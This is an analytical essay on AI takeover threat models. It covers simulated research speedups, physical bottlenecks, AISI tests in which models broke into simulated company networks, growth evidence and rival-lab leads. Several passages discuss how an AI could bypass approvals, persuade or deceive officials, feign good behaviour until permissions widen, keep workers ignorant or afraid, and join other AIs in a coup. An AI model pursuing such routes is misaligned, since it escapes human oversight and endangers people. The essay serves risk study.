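Luuk models research as a series of guesses. An agent faces a pool of ideas, most of them useless, and can find out whether an idea works only by testing it. Sometimes the agent picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is:

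chance of success = s + (1 − s) × r

Here s is selection skill, the share of picks in which the agent goes straight to the best idea, and r is the share of ideas in the pool that would work.

Suppose a superintelligence has a skill of 0.9 and an ordinary researcher has a skill of 0.1. If half of all ideas work, their chances of success are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred works, their chances are 0.901 and 0.109, so the superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast. However rare working ideas become, the speedup can't exceed the ratio of the two skills, which is 9.

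To check this, Luuk simulated agents that search for up to 100 discoveries, some of which require earlier ones. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. Two settings add ten steps that need a slow approval.

| Setting | Time at skill 0.1 | Time at skill 0.9 | Time with perfect skill | Gain from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most knowledge exists, no extra useless ideas** | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
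| **Most knowledge exists, many useless ideas** | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| **Digital** | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
| **Digital, with approvals** | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| **Physical** | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| **Physical, with approvals** | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

The gains range from 1.8 to 8.9 times, under the cap of 9. Even the agent with perfect skill needed 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

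Nearly all of that last gap comes from the decision to make physical tests 100 times as long, as Luuk more or less acknowledges. Dividing each time by the length of a test shows that the perfect agent ran about nine tests in both settings. In practice, the delay depends on how long each test takes. If each took a month, the perfect agent would finish in nine months, and the ordinary researcher, who needed about 88 tests, in more than seven years.

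The cap of 9 depends on a number nobody has measured. The ordinary researcher's skill of 0.1 is an assumption, and human scientists may do far worse than that on problems that have defeated them for decades. When Luuk lowered the baseline to 0.0009, the cap rose to 1,000 and the simulated gain reached 82. (It stopped there partly because the pool held only about 1,000 ideas, few enough for an almost random agent to work through most of them.)

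The model also assumes that only tests take time, so an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person gains nothing from its speed. This simplification is fair for fields where researchers mostly wait for results, but poor for fields where they mostly plan, calculate and write.

A ninefold gain would still be fast. If all of science and engineering sped up that much, a century of progress would take about eleven years. That is close to Forethought's estimate, reported by 80,000 Hours, that AI could produce 100 years of technological progress in under ten years.

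### Can an AI shorten the tests?

Luuk calls the fixed length of a test "the model's strongest structural commitment". A clever agent might find a quicker test, design one experiment that settles several questions, or work out a theory that makes the experiment unnecessary. According to the paper, researchers have to check any new method against reality before they can trust it, which also takes time. But they only need to do this once for each method, and every later test benefits. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

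The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists could otherwise spend months or years determining in the laboratory. But it learned to do so from a large collection of shapes that biologists had already worked out through decades of slow experiments. An AI can probably replace experiments most easily where people have already done many of them.

Tests also don't have to run one at a time, as they do in the simulation. If the perfect agent's nine physical tests were independent, nine sets of equipment could finish them in 100 units instead of 902. If each test depended on the one before, extra equipment would not help. Luuk expects most of the important tests in physical research to depend on earlier ones, and adds that an AI would need a lot of money and access to run many laboratories at once. Parallel tests would also help people, perhaps more than they would help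 the AI, because the ordinary researcher wastes far more tests.

Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could infer a lot from very little evidence, perhaps by reasoning alone. Luuk points to the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but could not detect until 2012. Mathematics needs no experiments, but a theorem gives no physical power until someone uses it to build something.

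The amount of unavoidable waiting depends on what a technology is for. In drug research, according to Luuk, making a new compound takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. The trials exist to protect patients. An AI developing a technology for its own use would not need permission to sell it, but would still need to know that it worked.

### Molecular nanotechnology

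The boldest claims about fast invention concern *molecular nanotechnology*, a hypothetical way of manufacturing products in which tiny machines assemble them from individual molecules. It plays a role in both Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's accounts of a fast takeoff. Bostrom expected a superintelligence with no rivals to develop this technology, or something better, because it would be useful for almost any final goal.

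The main argument that an AI could gain physical power quickly comes from biology. Living cells are full of molecular machines, and they copy themselves from cheap materials. 80,000 Hours notes that a fruit fly can reproduce a brain and a small working body in about a week, whereas a car factory cannot reproduce itself. If an AI could design machines that copied themselves as fast, it would need very little equipment to start with, because the first machines would make the rest. A takeover that relied on such machines would not need a robot industry or a long economic boom.

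Living cells show that machinery can copy itself, and do so quickly, but not that anyone could get a new kind right in the first few attempts. Evolution produced cells through an immense number of failures. An AI would have to build its first machines in laboratories staffed by people, with instruments they own and materials they sell, and each failed attempt could require another round of orders and deliveries. The AI could avoid some failures by simulating its designs if the simulations were accurate enough, but someone would have to establish that by experiment.

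Luuk describes a dilemma for people who expect invention of this kind to be fast. If the remaining problems are easy, intelligence adds little, because ordinary researchers would solve them nearly as soon. If they are hard, there are many doubtful ideas to test, and physical tests are slow. The simulation weakens the dilemma a little. Adding useless ideas to the pool raised the ordinary researcher's time from 22 units to 98, but the superintelligence's only from about 12 to 13. A problem can therefore become much harder for people while barely slowing an AI. The argument against fast invention has to depend on how long each test takes and how many must run in sequence.

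On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes to measure such disagreements by asking how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would happen in one year once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think the answer might be centuries. People with the slower view think AI also has to automate the physical work behind its own chips and power before progress speeds up that much. Outsiders would therefore see physical signs first, although the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster. Nobody has observed fully automated science, so the choice between these views depends on analogies and on models like Luuk's.

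### Computer networks

The evidence about the digital route is much better. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure how well AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company.

Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in. Its security design had also been reviewed, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Without human help, both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*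 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In April, AISI warned that models on its easier networks were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so success there did not show how they would fare against an alert defender. The same caution applies to Zero Energy, although models had already got into real companies' systems earlier in the year.

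A separate test gives a less lopsided result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed most of the challenges. OpenAI said that, on preliminary evidence, it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience at once (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

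Five hours is well within Luuk's limit of a couple of weeks, so at least part of the digital route is fast. Breaking into a company's network could give an AI information, and perhaps money and computing power. Control of anything physical would depend on what the network was connected to and who had to approve important actions.

In Luuk's simulation, required approvals made the superintelligence's digital search about five times as long, but the ordinary researcher's only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that compulsory delays slow a more intelligent agent disproportionately because it wastes so little time on anything else. This holds in relative terms, but the superintelligence still finished in about a third of the researcher's time. The simulation also assumes that agents must wait for approvals and cannot evade them. Luuk accepts that if every complicated system had a flaw that let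 an AI bypass its approvals, restricting the AI's control would ultimately be futile, and safety would depend on the AI's goals.

### People and institutions

An AI could get past many technical barriers if people authorized to open them acted on its behalf. Luuk thinks good procedures limit this danger too. If two people must approve an action separately, deceiving one of them isn't enough, and requiring a physical key stops the AI from acting through a computer alone.

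Such procedures protect institutions better against fraud than against a change of policy, such as the armed forces' decision to adopt Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. Luuk also mentions that companies have commercial reasons to give AI broad permissions and to remove approvals that slow it down. An AI could behave well and wait for them to do so.

Luuk sums up the paper's view of power in a short expression:

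competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions an agent can actually take, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI with an intelligence of 1 but only 0.1 for knowledge and control scores 0.12. A mediocre system with an intelligence of 0.3, knowledge of 0.5 and control of 0.8 scores 1.32, eleven times as much. Luuk compares such a system to political leaders of ordinary ability who inherited autocratic states and did enormous harm with them. The formula is a way of keeping track of the factors rather than a measured law, and control naturally comes out as the most important because it appears in every term. But the historical comparison makes sense without the arithmetic, since a general whose army follows orders can be dangerous without any new technology.

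How long this route takes depends on how many people an AI has to win over. It could hire a contractor in days and might persuade one official in an afternoon, but institutions usually take months or years to change whom they trust. Even Cortés, who recruited most of his army from the Aztecs' local enemies, needed two years to reach the final assault. Fear of a rival or a habit of relying on AI for advice might shorten the process a great deal.

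### Who would run the power stations?

An AI that got rid of humans early would lose the people who operate the power grids and make the chips it depends on. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes the classic form of this objection, that an attack on humanity would be a "murder-suicide". An AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to avoid this.

Byrnes believes AIs could manage without people after very little preparation, because he thinks a single gaming chip could run a human-level AI and that such an AI would quickly learn to operate any robot. If so, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of these AIs, which could do a wide range of physical work with whatever robots were available. A gaming chip draws a few hundred watts, so ten thousand of these AIs would need a few megawatts, roughly the output of a small solar farm in full sun.

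The reply is much weaker if he is wrong about the chips. An AI that needed a large data centre would also need cooling, spare parts and as much steady power as a town. Either way, chips eventually fail, and making new ones takes machines and purified materials from a long chain of specialised suppliers. Hundreds of millions of AIs could plan very well how to rebuild that industry, but they would have to do it with few robots and before too many of their existing chips wore out.

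Byrnes also mentions a slower reply that does not depend on his estimate. The AI gains power first, and people keep working while the world spends decades building chips and robots, until the AI no longer needs human workers. Engineers would still go to work at the power station and get paid, and some might never learn whose interests they served. The takeover would already have happened by the definition used here, so dependence on people can delay human extinction by decades without delaying a takeover. But people would have some leverage in the meantime, because workers who discovered the truth could stop work. The AI would have to keep them ignorant, contented or afraid.

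In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to cause and would not happen by accident, but they could not rule it out. They thought an AI would need all four of these abilities to succeed: to adopt extinction as an objective, to gain control of the necessary physical systems, to persuade people to help while concealing its purpose, and to keep going after society had collapsed.

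The RAND team deliberately set a high bar, since even the collapse of civilisation did not count unless everybody died. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI could take control first and then have as long as it liked. This is a good answer to the requirements for secrecy and for independence from people, because an AI already in charge could stop hiding and work towards independence. It does not support scenarios in which an AI goes from a laboratory to killing everyone within weeks, because that AI would need all four abilities at nearly the same time.

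### How fast could robots multiply?

An AI would need an enormous number of robots to stop depending on people. Car factories produce about 90 million cars a year. Drawing on work by Forethought and others, 80,000 Hours estimates that if car makers converted these factories to build robots, as American car makers switched to military aircraft in the Second World War, they might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

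A robot that worked day and night would work about as many hours as four full-time employees, so roughly 900 million robots could match the hours of the world's 3.5 billion or so workers. Converted car factories would take nine years to make that many at the low estimate of their output, and less than a year at the high one. At the rate in *AI 2027*, a million robots a month, it would take more than 70 years if output never rose. These figures leave out the time needed to convert the factories, and they assume that suppliers could provide enough motors, sensors and chips and that the robots could do the work.

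Output would probably rise because robots could build more robots. An economy today can double its factories, but it cannot double its workforce at will. With general-purpose robots it could double both, which would roughly double production. 80,000 Hours reports an Epoch AI calculation in which robots costing less than $10,000 each raise growth in world output to about 30 percent a year. Output would then double every 2.6 years, which is very fast by historical standards but slow compared with the months some people expect an intelligence explosion to take. If the machines also did research and improved themselves, growth would keep accelerating.

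Forethought expects energy to limit the number of robots before raw materials do. If robots were about as efficient as the human body, 5 percent of solar energy could run 100 trillion of them. A population of one billion robots growing 30 percent a year would reach that number in about 44 years. The fastest possible growth rate depends on how quickly a set of solar panels, chip factories and robots could build a complete copy of itself. Nobody knows how long that would take, and estimates based on car factories and on fruit flies differ enormously.

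If an AI needed hundreds of millions of new robots before it could take control, a visible industrial boom would come first, much as Christiano expects. But the robots could come later, as they do in *AI 2027*, if the AI could gain control through networks and people.

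## Which is arriving first, dangerous ability or economic growth?

In December 2026 the most capable AI models could break into a hardened, simulated company network in a few hours, while the world economy was growing at about 3 percent a year. At least one dangerous ability has arrived before any economic boom. But a takeover needs much more than the ability to break into networks, so it might still come after a boom. The order so far is weak evidence against the view that rapid growth will come first, since hardly anyone who holds that view expected rapid growth by 2026.

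### Growth and productivity

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) last published its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the standard forecast of world output, in October. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the world economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025 and that the IMF expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. War in the Middle East has pushed up oil prices, but Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that strong AI investment is offsetting the damage. So AI may already be adding to world growth, but not enough to lift it above its usual rate.

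American growth looks more dramatic, but it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, and output actually rose by 1.1 percent in the quarter. The annual rate was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, and the IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent for 2026 as a whole. The government first estimated the third-quarter rate at 3.4 percent. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) attributes much of the upward revision in investment to software, mainly because of new price data.

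Even 4.3 percent is less than half the 9 percent that Kokotajlo would count as a clear acceleration. Christiano's four-year doubling would require the whole world economy to grow about 19 percent a year.

Output per hour of work, or productivity, is a better sign of whether AI is changing how people work, because it doesn't rise simply when more people have jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first estimate of American productivity growth for the year to the third quarter in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and raised it to 2.4 percent in December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019, but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

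### Building data centres and using them

AI can raise output in two ways. Companies can build data centres, which counts as output even if nobody ever uses them, and people can use AI to produce more. Christiano expects chips and computing to lead the boom, so his forecast includes construction as well as use, but investors won't keep paying for data centres unless someone makes good use of them.

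So far, AI's economic effect is easiest to see in investment. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that American investment in information-processing equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of the economy. Spread over about four years, that increase is roughly half a percentage point of growth a year.

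The true contribution to American growth is smaller because much of the hardware comes from abroad. When a company imports $1 million of chips, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. In *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese report on the American figures, 牛 (2026) says that trade took 3.21 percentage points off third-quarter growth and links this closely to imported AI equipment. The chips count towards output in the countries that make them, so they still add to world growth.

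Jobs show the same imbalance. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that construction connected with data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022. They count 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023. Lichtenberg warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because companies can also shrink without layoffs, by not hiring, and construction jobs end when the construction is finished.

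Evidence of gains from using AI is patchier. According to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites, a quarter of American business establishments use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms predicted six months earlier. In computing and publishing, more than 60 percent do. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is climbing fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the year.

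The IMF doesn't expect AI to change world output much in the next few years. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the October forecast, describes a scenario in which AI investment pays off better and earlier than expected, and world output in 2029 is 0.6 percent higher than it would otherwise be. A four-year doubling would make it 100 percent higher. But the IMF's scenario assumes larger investment of today's kind, with better returns, so it has little bearing on what would happen if AI could do nearly everyone's job.

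### Forecasters were right about output and wrong about AI

Over roughly the past 18 months, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares what happened with the forecasts, including those of "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
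|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics** | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time** | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
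| **Share of work tasks that AI helps with** | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Effect on output and employment** | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still far too low. But both tests cover subjects in which a computer can check the answers, so AI has probably improved more on them than at work in general. They also don't measure secrecy or persuasion, which a takeover might need more than mathematics.

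Forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output (last row), but they underestimated how capable AI would become. This suggests that ability and output are less closely connected than many of them assumed, which is Kokotajlo's point. It is also possible that the effect exists but is still too small to see.

Revenue figures support Christiano's argument that AI would be very valuable well before it was dangerous. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much. Todd writes that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario. The pattern was similar in 2025, with sales ahead of the scenario and overall progress behind it.

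Christiano's 2023 proposal for scoring people who expect a sudden takeoff gives a rough idea of how much this evidence should count. AI revenue has since grown about a hundredfold, which covers two of the four tenfold increases that then separated it from $10 trillion. Someone who thought a sudden takeoff was equally likely to come during any of the four would have given a 50 percent chance to one happening before revenue got this far, while someone who agreed with Christiano would have given it almost none. Since no takeoff has happened, a person who thought the two views equally likely in 2023 should now favour Christiano's by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and Byrnes, who rejects the procedure, would not make it at all.

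Even $100 billion is also small compared with a world economy of about $100 trillion, and revenue growth could slow. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists a report that OpenAI's revenue is $20 billion below earlier projections.

### Why output might lag behind ability

The simplest reason is that AI still helps with only a small share of work. Suppose that AI did all of the 5.7 percent of tasks in Todd's figures instantly, and that people spent the time they saved on other work of equal value. The old amount of output would take 94.3 percent of the old time:

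1 ÷ 0.943 ≈ 1.06

Output would rise by a one-time 6 percent. If AI saved only a quarter of the time on those tasks, which seems more realistic, output would rise by about 1.4 percent. Spread over three years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in growth could easily hide.

By the same arithmetic, automating 30 percent of tasks would raise output by about 43 percent, or a little over 7 percent a year if it took five years. Kokotajlo guessed that growth might not accelerate noticeably until AI had automated about that share. His guess is roughly right, though half as much automation would probably also speed up growth noticeably.

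Reorganisation can also reduce measured productivity before raising it, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. For example, suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. The firm is paying those ten to develop a better way of working, but official statistics mostly don't count that as output, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Two years later everyone is back at their usual jobs and sales are $12 million. Productivity appears to have risen by a third from its low point, but the real improvement since the beginning is 20 percent.

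The American figures show no obvious dip. Perhaps most firms have not started to reorganise, or other improvements are offsetting the dip. The J-curve is a risky argument to rely on because people can use it to explain away every disappointing figure until the boom arrives.

Programming shows that economic gains can lag even where AI is very capable and widely used. AI Forecast Ledger lists a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. A better AI could also do the reviewing, which might quickly end the lag, but only in firms that trusted it.

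### How the record fits each view

Kokotajlo's delays would leave the economy growing at 3 percent while AI improves fast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would predict the same. Christiano's forecast also allows for it, because he was describing a later period, when AI would be much more capable than it is now. His test is also years from a result. Even if world growth jumped to 19 percent a year on 1 January 2027 and stayed there, output would not double until the end of 2030.

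So the growth figures barely help to choose between these three views. The revenue figures somewhat favour Christiano's. They are also slightly at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will take decades, but Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that sales measure an early step, since a company can buy AI long before changing how it works.

Workers received 52.7 percent of American business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, this share would fall as AI started to replace people. But it was falling long before modern AI, and a smaller share for workers does not show that voters have lost influence over the government.

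Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes two paths that match the main disagreement. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI first drives growth in many industries, and people learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because existing systems already seem almost capable enough to cause large changes, and partly because adoption can be quick once a technology is good enough. In the year since, the case that existing systems are close has become stronger, but growth figures don't yet offer much support for quick adoption.

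Forethought also suggests that people can partly choose whether dangerous ability or economic growth comes first. If the silent path is more dangerous, they could try to leave it by speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help governments and companies coordinate.

### Observations that would separate the views

A slowdown in data-centre building would help show whether recent productivity growth came from using AI or from the building boom. The IMF warns that investment could fall sharply if AI profits disappoint. If output per hour kept growing at 2.4 percent or more after such a fall, the use of AI would be a likely reason. If growth fell back towards 1.5 percent, the recent improvement probably owed more to the building boom, although a recession could make the cause harder to identify.

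Delays in adoption matter more for Christiano's disagreement with Kokotajlo. Christiano expects them to shrink because AI will help to develop and install AI products. People could measure the time from the first AI that can do most of a job to when half the firms in that trade use AI to do most of that job. If this delay is shorter for customer service than it was for programming, and shorter still for bookkeeping, growth has a good chance of arriving before a takeover. If delays stay at five years while AI keeps improving, that would favour the views of Kokotajlo or of Narayanan and Kapoor.

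Growth statistics can't show which of those last two views is right, so the evidence has to come from AI research itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen while the world economy grows at 3 percent. If AI did most of the research and progress then became several times faster, an early takeover would look considerably more likely. If progress hardly sped up, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would probably apply inside AI companies as well as in hospitals.

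Revenue will also become more informative as it rises. If it doubled every year from July 2026, it would reach $10 trillion in early 2033, and if it tripled every year, it would do so in autumn 2030. Either rate would be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's expectation that superintelligence will appear in a world much like today's. If revenue levelled off at a few hundred billion dollars while AI kept improving at research and at breaking into networks, Christiano would have to explain why such capable systems earned so little. The clearest early sign in his favour would be world economic growth above 5 percent a year for several years without a recession to rebound from, because growth was slightly slower than that even during the fastest doubling of the world economy so far.

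## Would rival systems or earlier failures stop an early takeover?

If AI improves gradually, several developers should have comparable systems at any time, and people should see weaker AIs fail before they face dangerous ones. Either could prevent an early takeover. Other companies' AIs might expose or outmatch a hostile one, and people might learn from a small failure how to avoid a disastrous one.

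### What a lead is worth

If a company stays three months ahead of its nearest rival while research runs ten times as fast as it does today, the rival will be missing improvements that would take two and a half years to make at today's pace.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead to overcome all opposition without a sudden jump. He thought a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could perhaps have conquered the world after the industrial revolution, though not for much of history before it. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster again, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company might keep one by not sharing its discoveries.

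One reader objected that if the Germany of 1939 had been transported to 1910, it would have lost the foreign trade its army depended on and might have collapsed despite its better weapons. An AI company that buys its chips and electricity from others has a similar weakness.

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in secret ideas. When everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ones to stay a year ahead. Here is what could happen to a company that starts with a one-year lead:

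| Everyone's pace of progress | If the company stays a year ahead, its rivals are missing | If it only keeps the same number of secret ideas, its lead is |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's pace** | 1 year of progress at today's pace | 12 months |
| **10 times as fast** | 10 years | 5 weeks |
| **30 times as fast** | 30 years | 12 days |

Kokotajlo's rough standard for a takeover is a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the normal pace. A company that stays a year ahead of its rivals could therefore take over once progress is 30 times as fast, but a company that only keeps its original secrets would get no closer to a 30-year lead.

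Whether the leading company keeps its lead depends on where the progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. But if 90 percent of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks dramatically. The wind represents discoveries that are available to everyone. After correcting his argument, he reached "something close to the opposite conclusion", because leads shrink automatically when most progress is shared.

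Kokotajlo made an exception for cases where 30 percent of the strategically relevant research happened inside one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought that would probably be enough. Scenarios that begin inside AI companies fit this exception, since the fastest research there depends on AIs that nobody else has. A commenter added that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, so a company could make a lot of progress before its secrets got out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

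Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AIs had gained control of the company. On this view, the company's main rivals may be other lobbyists and officials, and it might not need a lead in weapons technology.

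### When the gap between two countries closes

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models whether a country that falls behind in AI can catch up. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Either side can be a single country or a group of allies.

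When hardware is plentiful, the central part of the model comes down to two equations:

change in technology gap = −c × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = −d × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Here c describes how quickly the follower catches up in technology, and d how quickly it catches up in use. β describes how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ describes how much improvements in AI widen its use. If c and d are positive, the gaps close when β × ρ is smaller than c × d and grow when it is larger.

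For example, suppose c and d are both 0.2 and the two gaps start out equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap shrinks by about 10 percent a year and halves in seven years. If they are both 0.3, each gap grows by about 10 percent a year and doubles in seven years, so the leader pulls away even though the follower keeps copying its technology. In an intelligence explosion, c can become negative, because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The gaps then grow whatever the other values are.

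A chip shortage initially holds the leader back, because the leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows. But the leader has more income to spend on chips. If it expands its supply faster than the follower can, the shortage then protects its lead.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma sampled. For example, the value that determines whether technology leads reinforce themselves was drawn uniformly from a range in which five eighths of the values produce an intelligence explosion, so it is unsurprising that 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps involved such an explosion.

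The timing is more useful for judging early takeover. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average. To open such a gap in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's, which would be obvious. The model assumes that developers keep control of their AIs. It gives a reason to doubt that rivals would always catch up, but the dominance it describes would come with an enormous economic boom.

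Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. At its strongest, a policy of restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and learning prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. If AI research does speed itself up, rivals who wait for clear economic evidence will probably act too late.

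### How close the developers are in late 2026

No company currently has an obvious public lead. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the company's index of AI ability on 28 October, when only selected users could try it. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and trail the leading models by some months.

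Lifland and Kokotajlo's February estimate gave the leading American company a lead of zero to two months. A two-month lead over its rivals would equal 30 years of progress at today's pace only if progress became 180 times as fast. A six-month lead would require progress 60 times as fast. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 30-year standard is a guess about wars between countries, and an AI that persuaded officials to trust it might need a much smaller lead.

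Public rankings also leave out the models that matter most here, the stronger systems that the leading companies have not released. Nobody outside those companies can compare them. Models with similar general ability can differ greatly in a dangerous skill. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A rival one generation behind could look nearly as capable on an index and still be unable to defend its computers against the leader's AI.

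### Would rival AIs check each other or act together?

If several companies had similar AIs, they could use them to find security flaws, inspect each other's products and warn officials. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will use up the easy opportunities for gaining power, which Byrnes calls "free energy". That also depends on there being many well-behaved AIs. An AI that wanted to take over might then have to defeat other AIs as well as people.

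But having several AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will side with people. Max Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for thousands of superhuman AIs waiting until they could win together. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster might be a coup against humans by a coalition of powerful AIs. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs reach such a deal.

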